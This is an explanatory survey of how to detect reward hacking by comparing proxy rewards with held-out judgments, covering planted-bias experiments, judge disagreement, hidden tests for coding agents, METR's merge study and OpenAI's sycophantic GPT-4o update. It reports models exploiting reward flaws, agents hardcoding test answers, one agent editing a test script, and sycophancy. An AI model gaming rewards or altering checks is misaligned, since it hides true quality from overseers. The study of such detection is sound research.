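**Stopping training** makes sense if the gap is growing and judged quality has stopped improving. The best version may be an earlier checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when to stop without any judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric, relative to how likely it was with it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' reward. A gap that doesn't change the ranking of answers is a weaker reason to stop, since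 such gaps did no harm in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment.

Training can also continue with corrections based on audits of a checker's verdicts, as Moya and colleagues did. In their language model experiment, the checker's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this.

How to repair a reward depends on why it was rejected. A stronger verifier helps when the grader misapplies a good rubric, but an incomplete rubric needs new criteria, especially for what answers should avoid. If the reward favors a particular feature, developers can retrain it on pairs in which the version with that feature is labeled worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, the average difference between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

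Another option is to penalize the flagged features, which reduced the gap between the proxy and true rewards from 1.86 to 0.41 in Beigi and colleagues' simulated case. Akter and colleagues lowered the scores of suspicious answers, varied the judge or filtered the training data whenever their detectors flagged a problem. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained model rose from 52.1 to 60.4 percent.

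### Why a retest needs new judgments

Once developers use a judgment to repair the reward or choose a model, it is no longer held out. A reward fitted to 400 judgments will partly fit the chance variation in them, so it will agree with them better than with new ones. The old judgments are also about answers the chatbot wrote before retraining. After retraining, it may write different answers and exploit a different weakness in the reward.

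Searching many features for the cause of a rejection can turn up a false one. Suppose the reward is sound, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, and developers split 400 answers in half by each of 20 unrelated features. The largest difference in mean residual between halves will typically be about 0.05 by chance. A developer who penalizes that feature will be correcting a fault that does not exist. Developers can guard against this by searching half of the judgments and checking the result on the other half.

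Choosing among repaired models is risky even if each gets its own judgments. Suppose developers train ten versions that all still overstate quality by 0.05, and judge 200 answers from each. Each version has about a 19 percent chance of passing the residual test, so there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one passes. If they then judge 200 new answers from the version that passed, it has only a 19 percent chance of passing again. Landesberg and Narayan warn of this problem when developers scan many policies, and recommend choosing the important comparisons in advance.

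Detectors of reward hacking should also be tested on data that wasn't used to tune them. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors of reward hacking in games and simulated control tasks. They chose the thresholds by cross-validation on the same 2,156 expert-labeled episodes that they used to measure accuracy, so the reported precision of 78.4 percent and recall of 81.7 percent may be too high. Akter and colleagues later reported the same two figures for the Evaluator Stress Test, so the figures are poor evidence about that test in particular.

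Before developers start looking for the cause, they can set aside prompts and part of the rating budget for a retest. They should also reserve some raters, since people whose verdicts shaped the new reward may share its errors. They can collect the judgments only after the retrained chatbot has written its answers.

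## How the comparison has performed in practice

Researchers and companies have often compared a proxy score with a separate assessment of the same outputs, but rarely as a formal test, apart from Landesberg and Narayan's experiments. The informal comparisons are still useful because in most of the cases below, someone knew the right answer in advance or established it later, so we can check whether a gap between the score and the assessment pointed to a real fault in the proxy. These cases are better evidence that a faulty proxy produces a gap than that a gap can be trusted as a sign of a fault, because few of the studies measured false alarms.

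### A second reward model as the reference

Gao and colleagues ran simulations that tracked a proxy and a known true reward throughout optimization. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score defined the true reward, so the reference had no error.

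Both scores rose at first. The gold score then peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. When the chatbot kept the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the chatbot from its starting policy. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For this kind of selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that rate.

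If α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.6 when d = 3, which means keeping the best of 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000 and used it to predict results up to n = 60,000. A similar curve, with log d in place of the second d, fitted the reinforcement learning results. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the chatbot could optimize them further before quality fell.

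The fall in the gold score is more informative than the widening gap between the proxy and gold scores. If the proxy's only fault is independent, normally distributed noise, selecting answers by their proxy score opens a gap but never lowers expected quality. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues could rule out noise of this kind as the only fault without a formal test. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The study has no false-alarm rate, and its design excludes errors in the human labels.

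*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. The relationship is now well measured for simulated preferences, but the reference is still a model rather than human judgment.

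Checking a reward model's accuracy before training a policy on it does not replace judging the optimized policy's own outputs. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the performance of the resulting policy under best-of-n selection, and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

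### Holding out half of the preference data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked a proxy reward without collecting new human judgments. They split their existing human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimized chatbots on the first model's scores and scored the chatbots with the second model as a check. Before comparing the scores, they subtracted each model's average score on the same set of answers so that both had the same zero point.

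The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the chatbot had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

A gap between the two models is weak evidence about reward misspecification. Both models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, so the gap mainly reveals errors that depend on which comparisons each model was trained on. Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because the two models may fail in the same way. They reported no formal test or false-alarm rate for the gap.

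They also had crowdworkers compare versions of a chatbot from different stages of training, and used the results to calculate Elo scores. Elo is a rating scale from chess, and here a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The reward model's scores, converted to the same scale, predicted much more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

A difference in the prompts explained a significant part of what looked like a large fault in the reward. When the researchers measured the reward, the chatbot wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had begun, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the versions they were comparing. When the researchers applied the reward model to those whole conversations, its predictions came closer to the crowdworkers' preferences.

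Another possible cause is that preferences don't add up as the formula assumes. If version A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 98 percent of the time. The true share may be lower even if the reward model predicts both of the smaller comparisons correctly. A developer who tested the original gap would have rejected the null hypothesis, but would have been wrong to attribute the whole gap to the reward.

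### Planting a known bias

Researchers can know exactly what is wrong with a reward if they put the fault there themselves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called CHERRL for this purpose. An AI judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature:

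proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The average gap between the proxy and clean scores is half the share of answers with the feature. If 40 percent of answers contain it, the gap is 0.20.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters separately on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. In each subject, they tried a bonus for each of four features: particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in instruction following and the fixed format in medicine, perhaps because those features were too rare for the model to discover. A misspecified reward may therefore do no visible harm during a particular training run.

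The researchers dated the start of reward hacking to the first training step at which the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. They used 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. They gave several AI detectors the training records without the clean scores and asked them when the hacking began. The table compares three of these detectors: the researchers' own detection agent, the coding agent Claude Code running a small model, and a monitor that examined each step separately.

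| Task and rewarded feature | Reference start (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code with Haiku | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 150 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 331 | 283 |
| Medicine, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 100 | Missed |
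| Medicine, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 101 | Missed |
| Medicine, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 158 | Missed |

The detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps, and most of its total error came from the format setting, where the reference varied by 142 steps depending on the thresholds. Claude Code with Haiku raised one alarm about 300 steps too early. This comparison covered only runs with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Runs without hacking would have served the same purpose as the benign policies in the Wordle study.

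The clean score comes from an AI judge, so it does not correct for the judge's own biases. Separate benchmarks provide some outside evidence. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The models that exploited particular words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training but still doing slightly better than the model before training. A developer choosing between the old and new versions would want to know how each compares with the original model, as well as the size of the gap.

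The model first exploited the features that most often accompanied good answers at the start of training. A calibration function fitted on the starting policy may learn the same association, so the error would appear in the residuals only after the model began adding those features to bad answers too.

### Two judges and an unplanted fault

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking without deliberately introducing it. They trained models on medical and science rubrics, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the current model on questions from other benchmarks and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, which made it too expensive for training but affordable for periodic checks.

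In medicine, the stronger judge's score for a model with 8 billion parameters peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72 percent, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600.

Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from the size of the gap at any one time, because one judge may be stricter. They reason that a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. This amounts to testing the hypothesis that the gap has not grown, but they do so by eye, without a standard error. They concede that the stronger judge's errors could change as the model changes. As evidence against this, they point to the criteria the training judge wrongly credited and the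 increasingly uniform style of the answers, both of which suggested the model was using templates.

The science result is more convincing than the medical one. A peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so it is partly luck. If each measurement had an independent chance error of one point, the highest of 30 would be about two points too high on average, even if quality stayed constant. That could explain much of the decline in medicine, where the average from step 400 to step 600 was only three points below the peak, but not the 21-point fall in science. The bias may be smaller, because the measurements used the same questions and their errors were probably not independent, but a standard error for the medical decline would have helped.

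The researchers then removed a random 30 or 50 percent of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no trick would earn credit every time. In science, removing half raised the stronger judge's average score for the large model over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4 to 57.4 percent, and the gap shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points. The model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the change reduced the hacking but didn't end it.

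However, the gap was not always a good guide to quality. In the smallest medical model, removing 30 percent of the criteria raised the stronger judge's score by 1.7 points, but the gap grew slightly, from 50.0 to 50.7 points. Both judges applied the same rubrics, so the gap could not reveal omissions from the rubrics like those Mahmoud and colleagues found. The study did not include a sound reward as a control or report a false-alarm rate.

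### Held-out tests as a detector of cheating

In programming, a developer can show an agent some of a problem's tests and hide the rest. The visible tests act as the proxy, and the hidden ones act as the held-out judgment. An agent that hardcodes the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well the comparison works. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems and hid 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The researchers flagged a program if it passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, and a person then reviewed it.

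| Problems | Alarms | Cheating | Shortcut that works only in some cases | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 clear problems | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 ambiguous problems | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Half of the alarms were for cheating, but this figure depends heavily on the ambiguous problems, some of which were almost impossible to pass without hardcoding. On the clear problems, only two alarms in nine were for cheating, or five in nine if we include shortcuts such as always printing 0 for large inputs.

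The false-alarm rate was nevertheless low. On the clear problems, about 262 of the agents' legitimate programs passed the visible tests, and only four of those, or 1.5 percent, failed a hidden test. Three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. False alarms made up a large share of all alarms because cheating was rare.

The hidden tests caught 7 of the 14 known cases of cheating. Three of the others involved programs that failed even the visible tests, so the comparison could not flag them. The remaining four programs passed all the tests. In one of these cases, Gemini wrote a correct program but edited the test script along the way. The hidden tests also missed three of the six shortcuts that passed the visible tests on clear problems, because the benchmark's tests covered too few kinds of input. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

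The alarm was a fixed rule with no calculated error rate. Each of the four false alarms involved a program that failed exactly one hidden test, so requiring two failures would have prevented them all. But Gabor and colleagues note that agents often mix cheating with real problem-solving and pass many hidden tests, so a stricter rule might miss more cheating. Anyone adopting the stricter rule would need to test it on new programs, since it was derived from these results.

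AI judges that read the code did better than the hidden tests. On clear problems from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. People reviewed the flagged programs but only spot-checked the rest, so a trick that fooled every detector would probably have counted as legitimate, making all the miss rates look too low.

### Passing the tests and passing review

A real software project may reject code that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures the difference between passing tests and being accepted. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real issues in open-source software and automatic tests check the result. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.

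Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and said whether they would merge each one. Nearly all these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so many of the rejections of the AI models' work reflected the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency. On average, the models' pass rate on the tests was 34.9 percentage points above the rate at which maintainers would merge their work. To correct for the reviewing process, METR divided the merge rates by 0.68, which raises a rate of 34 percent to 50 percent. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Almost a third of the original gap therefore came from the reviewing process.

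The human changes also make a residual test possible, because they show how often maintainers accept code that passes the tests. METR's averages imply that maintainers would merge about 39 percent of the AI changes that passed, compared with 68 percent of the human ones:

mean residual = 0.39 − 0.68 = −0.29

If we treat the reviews as independent, the standard error is about 0.074, so the gap is 3.9 standard errors and chance is a poor explanation. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample, which METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't account for. Including it would raise the standard error to about 4.3 points, and the gap would still be more than five standard errors from zero.

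This comparison has the best control of any in this section, but the two groups still differed. The human developers could revise their work after feedback, while each model had one attempt. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, since their projects had already merged them. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the adjusted gap too large. METR does not interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities.

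The reasons for rejection help identify the fault. Some changes failed to fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have detected. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the benchmark's tests were not designed to check. The second group shows that the score leaves out some of what maintainers want, even when all the test results are correct.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected changes that maintainers would have accepted. This happened for 1 of 27 issues in a small, non-random sample. The evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates was growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different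 for newer ones.

An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and there was no baseline of human-written changes. The study could show that passing code was often unfit to merge, but not how much of the rejection rate was due to the reviewers.

### A launch in which the signals disagreed

Before launching its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI had several assessments and had to decide which to believe. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

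| Evidence before launch | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic evaluations | Generally good | None measured sycophancy specifically |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | Trials of this kind rely partly on thumbs ratings, which were now also part of the reward |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behavior was "slightly off" | The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy |

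OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later, after early use made the problem clear.

The user trial provided new data, but its errors were not independent of the proxy reward's errors. The same was true of the immediate ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment. The expert testers' judgment was a better reference because they knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave and relied less on whether an answer pleased them.

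OpenAI describes no formal comparison between the experts' judgments and the other signals. It also does not report how often the experts had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about most updates, this warning was weak evidence that looks decisive only in hindsight. Developers could have tested these doubts by asking the experts to rate a few hundred answers from each version for sycophancy, without telling them which version wrote each answer.

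After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches based on qualitative evidence, even when user trials looked good. This should catch more similar faults, but it will also delay some sound updates. The company would need to record the outcomes of both kinds of warning to know how often that happens.

### High agreement with many missed effects

The longest record of this kind comes from outside AI training. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined whether 14 days of data could replace a 63-day wait in experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms. Each experiment randomly assigned members to the existing version or to one of several alternatives, with 1,098 alternatives in all.

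The researchers used regression to predict each member's average outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of data. They used the difference between two groups' average predictions as a short-term estimate of an alternative's effect, called a surrogate index. They then checked whether this estimate led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

The index's conclusions matched those from the 63-day results about 95 percent of the time. But it identified only 65 percent of the alternatives that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results (its recall). Those results supported 79 percent of the alternatives the index recommended (its precision). The index never recommended an alternative that turned out to be significantly harmful.

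These figures are compatible because most alternatives had no clear benefit. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 alternatives deserve to launch according to the 63-day results. The published precision and recall then give approximately these numbers:

| | Launch at 63 days | Do not launch at 63 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index recommends launch | 65 | 17 | 82 |
| Index does not recommend launch | 35 | 883 | 918 |
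| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The index and the later results agree on 948 alternatives, or about 95 percent, but the index misses 35 of the 100 good ones. Almost all of the agreement is on alternatives that are not worth launching by either measure. A rule that never launched anything would agree with the later results 90 percent of the time and find no good alternatives. In an audit of AI rewards where faults were rare, a detector could likewise agree with human reviewers on nearly every case and still miss a third of the faults.

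Zhang and colleagues also describe the 95 percent as agreement on statistical significance, but that is hard to reconcile with their other figures. About 86.5 percent of effects were not significant by the index, compared with 79 percent by the 63-day results. If both shares cover the same alternatives, the two methods could have agreed on at most 92.5 percent of them. The 95 percent figure is more consistent with agreement on whether to launch.

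The average difference between the two estimates was close to zero, so a test of the average error would probably have detected no problem. The estimates still differed in individual experiments, and large differences were more common than a bell curve would predict. The researchers did not formally test the index's assumption that the early outcomes capture all of an alternative's later effects.

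The 63-day outcome was an imperfect reference too. It included the first 14 days, which made some agreement automatic. It also had its own sampling error, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been real improvements that the longer measurement missed by chance.

Whether a recall of 65 percent is acceptable depends on how valuable the saved time is. The researchers calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53 percent more experiments to gain as much from short ones as from long ones, and that shortening experiments from two months to two weeks could increase their number by up to 300 percent. But a developer checking a reward before a single important release cannot make up for a missed fault by running more experiments.

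*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a similar contrast in AI judges. One judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings across answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts. But when the judge chose among four answers to each prompt, the improvement over random choice was only 21 percent of what perfect selection would have achieved.

Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Recognizing such prompts does not help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt. For those choices, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of the pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised its share of the possible improvement from 21 to 61 percent on a separate set of 7,000 pairs, although 500 of those pairs were easy because one answer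 was deliberately unhelpful.
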